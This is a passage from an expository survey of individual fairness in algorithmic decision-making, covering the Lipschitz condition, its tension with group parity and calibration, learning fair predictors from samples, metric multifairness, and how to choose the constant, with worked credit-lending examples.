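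Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, found a related conflict without separate clusters. They look for the adjustment to a predictor's scores that achieves parity with the least change, measured by squared error. The best adjustment matches people by their rank within their own group. If S and T are equally large, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in S and from 0.2 to 1 in T, this adjustment raises every score in S by 0.1 and lowers every score in T by 0.1. A person in S who started at 0.5 ends up at 0.6, while a person in T who started at 0.5 ends up at 0.4. If the metric is the difference in original scores, these two people are at distance zero, so their adjusted scores violate the Lipschitz condition for every finite L.

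Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens for every L whenever the original scores lack parity, provided the scores vary continuously and the adjusted predictor must be able to score any applicant from either group. Moving only partway to parity does not help, because any difference at distance zero is a violation. Under the more lenient ε-δ variant, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the lender in this example can make a quarter of the adjustment, which reduces the gap between the group averages from 0.2 to 0.15. Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as one between similarity of position in the whole population and similarity of position within one's own group.

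### Fair affirmative action

When society wants parity even though the groups are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose enforcing parity while relaxing the Lipschitz condition between groups and keeping it within each group. They reason that preferential treatment means treating members of the two groups differently, and that the metric may be less reliable across groups than within them.

The method first assigns each member of S a probability distribution over members of T, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T. Of the assignments that satisfy the Lipschitz condition within S, it chooses the one with the smallest average distance between members of S and their counterparts in T. It then solves the fairness linear program for T alone, where the loss for each member of T also includes the losses on the members of S assigned to that person. Each member of S receives the outcome of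 a counterpart in T, drawn from the assigned distribution.

On the credit scale, the plan with the smallest average distance sent S's applicants at 0.2 to 0.4 and those at 0.6 to 0.8. The first step cannot use this plan, because the two kinds of applicant are only 0.4 apart but get entirely different counterparts, at total variation distance 1. The best permitted assignment sends each applicant to the same level as in that plan with probability 0.7 and to the other level with probability 0.3, which raises the average distance from 0.2 to 0.26. The result below assumes that the second step gives T's applicants approval probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8.

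| Applicant | Probability under f(x) = x | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| S at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| S at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| T at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| T at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 60%, and each satisfies the condition internally. Only one pair across the groups violates it. The applicants from S at 0.6 and from T at 0.4 are 0.2 apart, but their approval probabilities differ by 0.28. The applicant from S at 0.2 also has a better chance than the one from T at 0.4, which the condition permits. The strongest applicants in S gain less than the weakest, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks to 0.16, while the applicants in T, who are also 0.4 apart, keep a difference of 0.4.

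Dwork and colleagues bound the average violation. For each member of S, the violation is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment from any member of T exceeds the permitted distance. Its average over S is at most the average distance from the first step, here 0.26. This bound does not protect any particular person, and it is weak when the groups are far apart. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment on income data in which enforcing parity reduced individual fairness more when the groups were further apart.

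The repair still does better than deleting the constraints between groups. Because the first step keeps counterparts as close as possible, a lender cannot easily meet the parity requirement by favouring the weakest members of S. Dwork and colleagues also suggest replacing the metric with the closest one under which S and T have a small earthmover distance. The new metric would treat the strongest members of S as similar to the strongest members of T, on the view that unequal access to resources has hidden the potential of those in S. Dwork and colleagues' method handles one protected group, and they left overlapping groups for future work.

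Parity also limits accuracy when outcomes differ between groups. Zhao proved that, under parity, the average absolute errors in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, the errors add up to at least 0.2, even if a predictor without the parity requirement could be perfect. When one group is small, most of this error can fall on that group with little effect on overall accuracy.

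### Calibration and true risk

Calibration within groups means that scores match actual frequencies in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this is appealing because, if a score of 0.3 meant a higher risk in one group than in another, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

A calibrated predictor's average score in a group equals the group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. The gap between the average scores of S and T is therefore the gap between their base rates. Since the earthmover bound applies to the same gap, a predictor can be calibrated in both groups and satisfy the condition only if

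|base rate of S − base rate of T| ≤ L·d_EM(S, T).

Suppose the two groups on the credit scale repay at rates of 0.3 and 0.7. The base rates differ by 0.4 and the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2, so a calibrated predictor needs L of at least 2. With L = 1, the groups' average scores can differ by at most 0.2, so the amounts by which the average scores differ from the base rates must add up to at least 0.2. If the groups are identical under the metric but their base rates differ, no finite L allows calibration. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the degree of miscalibration by the difference in outcomes between groups at each score, weighted by how well both groups are represented there.

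The same conflict arises between individuals. Suppose two people are at distance 0.1, but their true risks of default are 0.1 and 0.4. A predictor that reports both risks correctly is calibrated but violates the condition with L = 1. Reporting true risk satisfies the condition only if the true risks of any two people differ by no more than L times the distance between them. A calibrated predictor can avoid the violation by giving both people a score of 0.25, since calibration requires only that the average risk of people who share a score equal that score. The scores of any two people must still differ by no more than L times their distance.

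Giving everyone in a group the same score can harm some of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that puts its effort into predicting repayment outside a disadvantaged group and gives everyone inside it the same low score. If that score equals the group's average chance of repayment, the predictor is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it hurts the members who are likely to repay.

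They suggest that in many applications the difference in true risk is a natural task metric. A predictor whose scores equal true risk then satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, but calibration alone does not guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose half of S would repay with probability 0.1 and half with 0.5, while half of T would repay with probability 0.5 and half with 0.9. Scoring everyone at their group's average gives 0.3 to S and 0.7 to T, which is calibrated in both groups. People in S and T with a true probability of 0.5 are at distance zero from each other, but their scores differ by 0.4.

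Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every sufficiently large group in a rich collection, such as all groups that a small decision tree can pick out. If the collection includes the members of S who are likely to repay, the lender can no longer score them at the average for S. They prove that multicalibration sacrifices almost no accuracy. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) extends the idea to general similarity metrics and suggests combining a metric that preserves accuracy with one that corrects for past disadvantage.

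### Base rates in place of a metric

Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the principle of treating like cases alike works better for groups than for individuals. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Half of this requirement is that the average scores differ by no more than the base rates do. This is a Lipschitz condition in which each group is a single point and the distance between two groups is the difference between their base rates.

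The other half requires the scores to differ by at least as much as the base rates. If women reoffend much less often than men, a predictor that gives both groups similar scores violates this requirement. The individual version would require the outputs for any two people to differ by at least their distance. Combined with the original condition, this makes every output difference equal to the distance. Constant predictors are then ruled out whenever two people differ. With two outcomes, however, the combined condition can be met only if the metric places everyone on a line, as the credit scale does.

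Eva's main argument concerns the metric. A developer might let a learning algorithm find the features that best predict the outcome and build the metric from them. But that algorithm may itself be unfair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate models may also yield very different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them. This problem does not arise for groups because they have base rates.

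Eva goes through six discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent, and this solution can miss two of them. The other four, including open discrimination and redlining (using a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for race), give a whole group higher risk scores, and Eva finds that base rate tracking handles these as well as the Lipschitz condition does. The two it can miss are favouring weak minority candidates to create a bad track record, and rejecting a strong majority candidate to deflect complaints of bias. In both cases, a predictor can swap the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group without changing the group's average, so base rate tracking would not reveal the swap, although a suitable metric would.

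Eva replies that such a metric is not available, and that base rate tracking can be combined with other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration, which would detect many swaps. These criteria can detect widespread swapping but not a single swap. If a group includes 500 people who would repay, wrongly refusing one of them changes its false negative rate by 0.2 percentage points, too little for an auditor to distinguish from chance. However, Eva notes a proof that base rate tracking and equalized odds conflict in all but trivial cases. Past discrimination can also affect base rates, because they depend on recorded outcomes. Eva treats that as a question about the data and the decisions, separate from whether the predictor is fair.

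### Fairness as stability

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) express individual and group criteria in a single form. They call a predictor fair if its outputs change little under a specified perturbation of the population, and different perturbations give different criteria.

For individual fairness, the perturbation moves each person by at most a distance ρ in the task metric. A predictor is Lipschitz with constant L exactly when, for every ρ, no such move changes anyone's output by more than Lρ.

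For statistical parity, the perturbation changes the proportions of the two groups but leaves the people within each group as they are. If a predictor approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall approval rate is

0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π.

As π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. It would stay constant only if both groups had the same approval rate, which is statistical parity. The Lipschitz constant of the overall rate, as a function of π, is 0.4, the same as the parity gap. If the group proportions change only among people with a positive outcome, such as those who would repay, the approval rate among them stays constant only if both groups have the same true positive rate, which is equal opportunity.

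This view is useful in practice because models are often applied to populations whose group proportions differ from those in the training data. Taturyan and colleagues train predictors to keep the overall rate close to a chosen target across a range of proportions, a stricter requirement than parity. In one test, predictors trained on data from California kept the rate closer to the target in 11 other states than the comparison methods did.

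Individual and group fairness still conflict when both are written as limits on a Lipschitz constant. The individual constant describes how outputs vary between people, and the group constant describes how an average varies with the group proportions, so a predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. On the credit scale, f(x) = x has an individual constant of 1 and a group constant of 0.2, while approving only the applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 gives an individual constant of 5 and a group constant of 0. The earthmover theorem bounds the group constant for parity by the individual constant times the earthmover distance. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for achieving the two kinds of fairness remain structurally different, and their training method covers only group criteria.

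## What is proved when the predictor is learned from a sample

The results about groups hold for any predictor that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but a lender first has to find one. Lenders usually train a model on past applicants and then apply it to new ones. A model trained on 1,000 applicants may satisfy the condition for all 499,500 pairs of them and still violate it for many pairs of later applicants.

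Rothblum and Yona point out that a random sample can miss a small part of the population. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, no pair in the training data will show whether the model treats its members badly. A larger sample makes absence less likely for any given group, but a smaller group may still be missing. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, found that the German Credit data, a common benchmark of 1,000 loan applicants, include no single women.

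Group criteria generalize to new people more easily than the Lipschitz condition because they concern averages. The Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair of people, so a single unseen pair can violate it. According to *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), a parity gap measured on training data reliably indicates the gap in the population if the predictor does not depend too closely on the particular sample and neither group is very small.

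### A simple task that perfect fairness makes infeasible

A more careful learner cannot always solve this problem in a reasonable time. Rothblum and Yona construct a prediction task that is trivial without a fairness requirement and has a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate predictor. They prove that a polynomial-time learner required to produce a perfectly fair predictor can do little better than guess.

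The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Nobody has proved this, although much of modern cryptography depends on it. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

In a simplified version of the task, each person has m features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the outcome is the last feature. A predictor that outputs this feature is always right.

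The metric depends on a public string y of 2m bits. Two different people with the same outcome are at distance 1. For two people with different outcomes, a second string has a 1 wherever their other m − 1 features differ and a 0 wherever they agree. They are at distance 0 if the generator turns this second string into y, and at distance 1 otherwise. Anyone who knows y can quickly compute the distance between any two people.

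The proof compares two ways of choosing y. In the first, someone picks a secret seed at random and publishes the generator's output as y. Everyone then has a hidden counterpart, who has the opposite outcome and whose other features differ exactly where the seed has a 1. Counterparts are at distance 0, so a perfectly fair predictor must give both the same probability p. Its errors on the two are 1 − p and p, which average 1/2. The population splits into these pairs, so every perfectly fair predictor has an average error of exactly 1/2.

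In the second case, y is a truly random string. There are 2^(2m) strings of this length but only 2^(m−1) seeds, so the chance that some seed produces y is at most 2^−(m+1). Almost certainly, then, nobody has a counterpart, so any two people are at distance 1 and the condition permits any predictor. The predictor that outputs the last feature is then perfectly fair and always right.

A polynomial-time learner cannot distinguish the two kinds of y, so it must behave almost identically in both cases. If it usually returns an accurate predictor when y is truly random, it also usually returns one when counterparts exist, and that predictor violates the condition. A learner that avoids violations must therefore return a nearly useless predictor in both cases. Training data does not help, because a sample of feasible size almost never includes both a person and their counterpart.

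The theorem rules out only efficient learners that must work for any metric. A learner with exponential time could solve the task by checking every pair of people for each candidate predictor. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their metrics are contrived, and they left open whether more natural metrics avoid the problem.

### Allowing a small share of violations

Their solution is to relax the condition. A predictor h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

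Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

A pair may exceed the Lipschitz bound by up to the slack γ without counting as a violation, and α is the largest share of pairs that may exceed it by more than γ. In the first example with three loan applicants, two pairs exceeded the bound by 0.1 each. Neither counts as a violation when γ is 0.1, but both do when γ is 0.05.

The task with hidden counterparts is now easy. Two people drawn at random are counterparts with probability only 2^−m, so the accurate predictor qualifies for any α at least that large. Yet each person still gets the opposite prediction to someone at distance 0 from them.

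Violations can also be concentrated on a few people. Suppose α is 0.01 and the population has 10,000 members, who form about 50 million pairs. The definition then allows about 500,000 violations. Fifty people form about 500,000 pairs with everyone else, so a predictor could mistreat those 50 relative to everyone else and still satisfy the definition. All 50 could belong to the same small minority. A lender could instead refuse 500 people while approving 1,000 equally qualified others, since those two groups also form 500,000 pairs.

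Larger groups have some protection. Rothblum and Yona prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can be in violation with more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.01, for example, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population. This holds for every sufficiently large group, even one that nobody specified in advance, whereas the multicalibration of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protects only groups in a predefined collection.

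### How large the sample must be

Approximate fairness does carry over from a sample to the population. How large a sample this takes depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class of predictors the learner can choose from, which measures how well the best predictor in the class can match purely random labels. For many classes, it equals r/√N for a sample of N people, where r is a constant. Rothblum and Yona prove that a sample of order

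N = r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² · ε_γ²)

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every predictor in the class that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair in the population. The guarantee has to cover the whole class because the learner picks its predictor after seeing the data. Halving both tolerances, ε_α and ε_γ, makes the required sample 16 times as large.

The pairs in a sample are not independent, and the proof has to account for this. Among 1,000 people, each person appears in 999 pairs, so one unusual person can affect all of them. Rothblum and Yona therefore divide the sample into a matching, a set of about 500 pairs in which nobody appears twice. These pairs are independent draws from the population of pairs, so standard results for independent samples apply. Using all 499,500 pairs is also valid, but they find that it does not make the estimate converge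 at a faster rate.

A second difficulty is that a pair either violates the condition or doesn't, so a tiny change in the predictor can switch its status. The proof replaces this jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε_γ. A narrower ramp is closer to the real count but requires a larger sample, which is why ε_γ appears in the formula.

The constants in the proof are so large that, for linear predictors with tolerances of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires a sample of about 1.3 billion people. This is a worst-case bound. Far fewer people may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Testing one finished predictor on new people takes far fewer people. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, about 740 independent pairs (1,480 people) are enough to estimate the share of pairs that violate the condition to within 5 percentage points with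 95% confidence.

Balashankar and Lees applied the formula separately to groups in the Adult data, a benchmark for predicting income. Of the four groups they formed by race and sex, Black men needed the largest sample for a linear model but had the second fewest records, 2,616 compared with 19,174 for white men. Balashankar and Lees left out the formula's constants, so they could rank the groups by the sample size needed but not calculate how many records each required.

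### Making the problem convex

A fair predictor can be hard to find even with a large enough sample. Efficient methods for training linear models rely on convexity, which here means that the average of any two permitted predictors is also permitted. A limit on the number of violations lacks this property, because if two predictors each badly violate the condition for a different pair, their average may violate it for both pairs.

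Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average size of the violations instead. The excess for a pair is

max(0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)).

For linear predictors, limiting the average excess to τ gives a convex problem that a learner can solve in polynomial time. The solution is also approximately fair, because at most a fraction τ/γ of pairs can then have an excess above γ. To keep that fraction to at most α, the learner sets τ = αγ, which is 0.001 for α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

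In exchange, the guarantee of accuracy is weaker. The learned predictor comes close to the accuracy of the best predictor whose average excess is at most 0.001, but some (0.01, 0.1)-fair predictors have a larger average excess and may be more accurate. A predictor stays within the limit if, for example, it exceeds the permitted difference by more than 0.0005 for at most 0.05% of pairs. Perfectly fair linear predictors always meet the limit, so the learned predictor is at least nearly as accurate as the best of them.

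In Rothblum and Yona's setting, a linear predictor's probability changes by at most half the distance between two people's features, so it suits a task with a sharp threshold poorly. Logistic predictors, which pass a linear score through an S-shaped curve, can change faster, but their fairness constraints are not convex. Rothblum and Yona overcome this by learning a linear predictor in a much larger feature space, where it can approximate the logistic one. The method takes polynomial time for a fixed limit on the curve's steepness, but the time grows exponentially with that limit. Even for a steepness of 3 and tolerances of 0.1, their formula gives a sample size of more than 10^60 people, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

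### Learning from sampled distances

All of this assumes the learner can look up the distance between any two people. In practice, a regulator might only be able to have a panel of experts compare a limited number of pairs. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum study a learner that sees distances only for randomly drawn pairs. The distances may be noisy as long as they are right on average, and the metric can be too complicated for the learner to reconstruct.

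The learner cannot protect every pair on this basis, so the paper introduces metric multifairness, which protects sets of pairs. It starts from a collection C of such sets, called comparisons. One comparison might contain all pairs of a Black and a white applicant who both have stable jobs. A predictor f is metric multifair if, for every comparison S in C,

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ.

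If each comparison contained a single pair, the inequality would be the Lipschitz condition with slack τ. If C contains only broad comparisons, the protection is weak. Suppose group P has better credit than group Q overall, but both have many qualified members. The average distance between P and Q is then large, so a predictor can satisfy the inequality while scoring the unqualified members of P above the qualified members of Q. A comparison between the qualified members of both groups would rule this out. Kim and colleagues therefore want C to be as rich as possible, for instance every set of pairs that a short decision tree can pick out.

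A rich collection needs surprisingly few distances. If each comparison makes up at least a share q of the sampled pairs, the learner needs about

log(|C|/δ) / (q·τ²)

distances, where |C| is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance of failure. It only has to estimate the average distance within each comparison, and the same sampled pair can contribute to many of these estimates. With a million comparisons, q = 0.05, τ = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, this is about 370,000 distances, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A trillion comparisons would need less than twice as many. Kim and colleagues also prove that the dependence on log |C| is unavoidable, because with fewer distances a learner can do little better in the worst case than one that sees none.

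The learning algorithm adjusts a linear predictor in small steps. At each step, it searches for a comparison that the predictor clearly violates. If it finds one, it changes the predictor to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it changes the predictor to reduce the loss. The final predictor is the average of the predictors from the steps where it found no clear violation.

The number of steps does not depend on the size of C, but the time needed to search C at each step does. Kim and colleagues show how to speed up the search if there is an efficient way to find the set in C that best matches a given pattern of labels. Finding that set is often hard. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can achieve metric multifairness with near-optimal accuracy for every collection and metric. The paper's title includes "computationally-bounded" because the predictor is guaranteed to be fair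 only for comparisons that an efficient procedure can identify.

Metric multifairness also gives some protection to individual pairs. Suppose a comparison S contains mostly similar people, with an average distance of at most ε. The average difference in their scores is then at most ε + τ. It follows that for any p between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − p of the pairs in S satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + (ε + τ)/p,

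because if more than a share p had larger differences, the average would exceed ε + τ.

With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and p = 0.1, this protects 90% of the pairs, but only up to a slack of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Scores in this framework run from −1 to 1, so the slack is a quarter of the whole range. Two equally qualified people could have approval probabilities of 50% and 75%, and the remaining 10% of pairs could differ by more. With p = 0.5, the slack falls to 0.1, or 5 percentage points of approval probability, but only half the pairs are protected. To get a slack of 0.1 for 90% of the pairs, ε + τ must be at most 0.01. Reducing both ε and τ to 0.005 would achieve this, but the learner would need 36 times as many distances because of the smaller τ.

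Approximate metric-fairness protects every large enough group, but it requires the whole metric. When only sampled distances are available, a company can use metric multifairness instead, which protects only the comparisons in C. The company can also use this method to adjust the scores a finished model gives to a fixed list of people, without access to the model's training data. The guarantee then covers only the people on that list.

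### Extending a fair predictor to everyone

If the metric is known and obeys the triangle inequality, a lender can satisfy the original condition for everyone, including people it has never seen. A classical theorem, which *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) uses to study learned classifiers, states that any function on a sample extends to the whole space with the same Lipschitz constant. Suppose the sampled people xᵢ have probabilities f(xᵢ) that satisfy the condition. A new person x must then receive a probability between

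max over i of [f(xᵢ) − L·d(x, xᵢ)] and min over i of [f(xᵢ) + L·d(x, xᵢ)].

If the lender uses the same choice every time, whether the lower limit, the upper limit or the midpoint, the extended predictor satisfies the condition for all pairs. It still does after values below 0 are set to 0 and values above 1 are set to 1.

Suppose applicants A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, with L = 1 and the same distances as before. A new applicant who is 0.3 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.1 from C must receive exactly 0.4. Another who is 0.2 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from C can receive anything from 0.5 to 0.9. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the highest and lowest permitted values to measure how much the sample determines about a new person.

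Other individual criteria are harder to extend from a sample to the population. *Envy-freeness* requires that nobody would prefer someone else's outcome probabilities to their own. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) proves that for some populations with q features, no method can reliably extend an envy-free classifier from a sample of 4^q/2 people, even if the extended classifier is allowed to leave a small share of people slightly envious. For q = 10, that sample has about 524,000 people.

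The extension theorem is consistent with Rothblum and Yona's hardness result, because the extended predictor can be fair but useless. In their task, a new person is almost always at distance 1 from everyone in the sample. The limits are then 0 and 1, and the midpoint is 1/2 for nearly everyone.

The extension is accurate only if similar people have similar outcomes. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, analyse the case where the true function satisfies the Lipschitz condition but the data contains noise. Extending the raw data would reproduce the noise, so they split the sample into two parts. They use the people in the first part as reference points and assign each one the average observed outcome of nearby people in the second part. They then take the midpoint of the two limits. The resulting predictor satisfies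 the Lipschitz condition everywhere, even if the true function does not.

Hong and colleagues prove that, if that assumption holds, about ε^−(s+2) observations are enough for an error of about ε for every person at once, where s is the dimension of the space. About ε^−s reference points are needed to have one near everybody, and each needs about ε^−2 observations to average out the noise. The theorem also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for everyone. This is more plausible for a score measured with error than for a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, whose variability depends on its probability.

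### The cost of many features

The dimension appears in the exponent because Lipschitz functions are flexible. Suppose people have m features between 0 and 1, and the metric is the largest difference in any one feature. Then about (1/ε)^m people can all be at least ε apart, and a Lipschitz predictor can raise or lower each one's score independently by up to about ε/2. To get its error below this size, a learner needs information about each of them.

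*The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for optimisation. One example starts from an accurate but possibly unfair score and looks for the closest individually fair score, measured by the largest change in any person's score. Each query gives the algorithm the quality of its current candidate and a direction in which a small change would improve it. After T queries, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks like T^(−1/m), up to logarithmic factors.

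With ten features, halving the error therefore takes about 1,000 times as many queries. T counts queries, not people in a sample, so this limit on computation applies even when the original score is fully known. The algorithm that Bullins and colleagues describe also takes exponential time to select its queries, so the total work is greater than the number of queries suggests.

A similar drawback arises when a lender learns while making decisions. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a decision-maker who chooses between two options for each person and sees only the result of the chosen one. The probabilities of choosing each option must satisfy the Lipschitz condition for all possible people at every round. Xue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the condition.

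When the expected reward of each option is a linear function of the features, a decision-maker with no fairness requirement only has to learn on which side of a flat boundary each person falls, and regret after T people grows like √T. A fair policy cannot switch abruptly at the boundary, so it has to randomise for people near it. The best way to randomise depends on how many people are near each part of the boundary, so the decision-maker must learn a whole function along it. With m features, where m is at least four, this adds a term of order T^((m−2)/(m−1)) to the regret. Xue and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this term when the metric is the sum of the differences in features. Randomising does help in one way, by giving the decision-maker information about both options.

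The table shows how these costs grow, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features | Observations for an error of 0.1 (Hong and colleagues) | Queries for an error of 0.1 (Bullins and colleagues) | Regret after a million people (Xue and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 million | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 216,000 |

These figures assume that people vary in every feature and that the metric gives weight to each one. A feature with zero weight does not count toward the number of features. If the metric uses only a credit score, the relevant number is one, however much else the lender knows. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) similarly gives bounds that depend on the doubling dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded features if those features are closely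 related.

A lender can also avoid needing such a large sample by restricting itself to a simpler class of predictors. In Rothblum and Yona's theorem, the sample size needed for linear predictors does not grow with the number of features if the norms of the feature and weight vectors stay bounded. But the best linear predictor may be much less accurate than the best Lipschitz one, and the theorem guarantees only approximate fairness.

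## Choosing the constant and the tolerance

Most of the results so far assume a given metric and constant L. To apply the Lipschitz condition, a lender has to choose both, and neither choice is meaningful without the other.

### Only the product L·d matters

The Lipschitz condition limits a predictor only through the product L·d, so doubling every distance halves L. Whether a predictor satisfies L ≤ 1 therefore depends on how someone calibrated the metric.

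In the founding paper, this claim is meaningful because d(x, y) is designed to be the largest difference in treatment that x and y may receive. Differential privacy writes the multiplier explicitly as ε, which corresponds to L.

The claim means much less when the distance comes straight from the data. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* applies L ≤ 1 to the ordinary Euclidean distance between people's features for simplicity. Suppose a lender did this with income recorded in thousands of dollars. Two applicants whose incomes differ by $1,000 would be at least 1 apart, so the lender could always approve one and always refuse the other. With income in millions, the same two applicants, if otherwise identical, would be 0.001 apart and would have to receive almost equal probabilities of approval.

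Putting all features on a common scale removes the problem of units, but the scale is itself an arbitrary convention. If every occupation has its own 0-or-1 column, a nurse and a teacher differ in two columns and are at least √2 ≈ 1.4 apart. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, requiring L ≤ 1 then puts no limit on how differently it treats them.

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, took the weights of their metrics from logistic regressions and multiplied them by a constant so that the average weight was 1. The constant ranged from 0.5 to 5, depending on the data set. For a metric that adds up weighted differences, setting L = 1 after this rescaling is the same as setting L to that constant before it. The rescaling is harmless as a normalization, but it doesn't express a judgement about how similar any two people are.

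Yeom and Fredrikson also suggest reversing the usual procedure by finding a simple metric that fits a given model and then asking whether that metric is reasonable. A model always passes under the metric defined by its own outputs, and they prove that this is the smallest metric under which it passes. For a linear regression, the smallest weighted metric of the kind they consider adds up the differences in features, each multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient. A regulator can see from this metric how much difference in treatment each feature can cause. The condition holds with L = 1 by construction, so judging whether the model is fair depends entirely on judging whether the metric is reasonable.

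An error in the metric has the same effect as a change in L. Dwork and colleagues measure an approximate metric's quality by its distortion C, the largest factor by which any of its distances is too large or too small. A predictor with L = 1 under the approximate metric may have a constant as high as C under the correct one.

### The price of separating two people

Suppose one applicant repaid and another defaulted, and a lender wants a predictor that scores them 1 and 0. Their outputs differ by 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ L·d(x, y), or

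L ≥ 1/d(x, y).

The closest pair of people with opposite outcomes sets the minimum L, so one awkward pair loosens the limit for everyone. If that pair is 0.05 apart, L must be at least 20. With L = 20, predictions for two people 0.025 apart may differ by 0.5, and the condition no longer limits the difference between people 0.05 or more apart.

Let s be the distance between the closest pair with opposite outcomes. If the metric obeys the triangle inequality, L = 1/s is enough to score every defaulter 0 and everyone who repaid 1. The lender can do this by dividing each person's distance to the nearest defaulter by s and capping the result at 1. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use a similar construction in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to show that image classifiers can be both accurate and stable when the classes are far enough apart.

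They measured this separation in four image collections, taking the largest difference in any pixel as the distance. The closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart for handwritten digits, which requires an L of only about 1.4. For photographs of house numbers, after three faulty images out of 73,257 were removed, they were 0.094 apart, which requires an L of about 10.6. One fault was an image that appeared twice with different labels, and no finite L can fit such a pair.

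Two loan applicants with the same recorded features can have different outcomes without any error in the data, because one of them later falls ill or loses a job. No predictor that uses only those features can fit both outcomes. Nearly identical applicants with different outcomes can be fitted, but *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant, L, near close points of different classes. More data tends to bring such points closer together, which raises the L required. If 1,000 applicants have random positions on a credit scale from 0 to 1 and repayment is unrelated to those positions, the closest pair with different outcomes is typically about two millionths apart, so fitting every outcome requires an L of about 500,000. A lender that wants to report risk accurately needs only an L large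 enough to follow changes in true risk, which may be far smaller.

The bound also applies to scores, not decisions. With a cut-off at 0.5, the pair at distance 0.05 would receive different decisions if their scores were 0.51 and 0.49, which requires an L of only 0.4. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, demonstrates this on COMPAS data, which records American defendants and whether they reoffended. Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, which divided all differences between scores, and hence L, by ten. The share of sampled pairs that violated the bound fell from 22% to zero, but accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every defendant remained on the same side of the cut-off.

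The scores became much less informative. Their mean squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 from scoring everyone at 0.5. A lender that uses a cut-off of 0.5 can thus meet any positive L without changing any decisions.

### Asking people for the number

A limit is easier to interpret if it is based on pairs on which people agree. Suppose a panel decides that predictions for two applicants 0.1 apart may differ by at most 0.05, which gives L = 0.5. For two others, 0.4 apart, it allows a difference of at most 0.1, which gives L = 0.25. Using 0.25 respects both judgements but is stricter with the first pair than the panel wanted. If such ratios vary widely, the metric doesn't match the panel's views, and changing L won't fix the mismatch. This method justifies the limit for the pairs the panel saw, but for other pairs it assumes that the permitted difference grows in proportion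 to distance.

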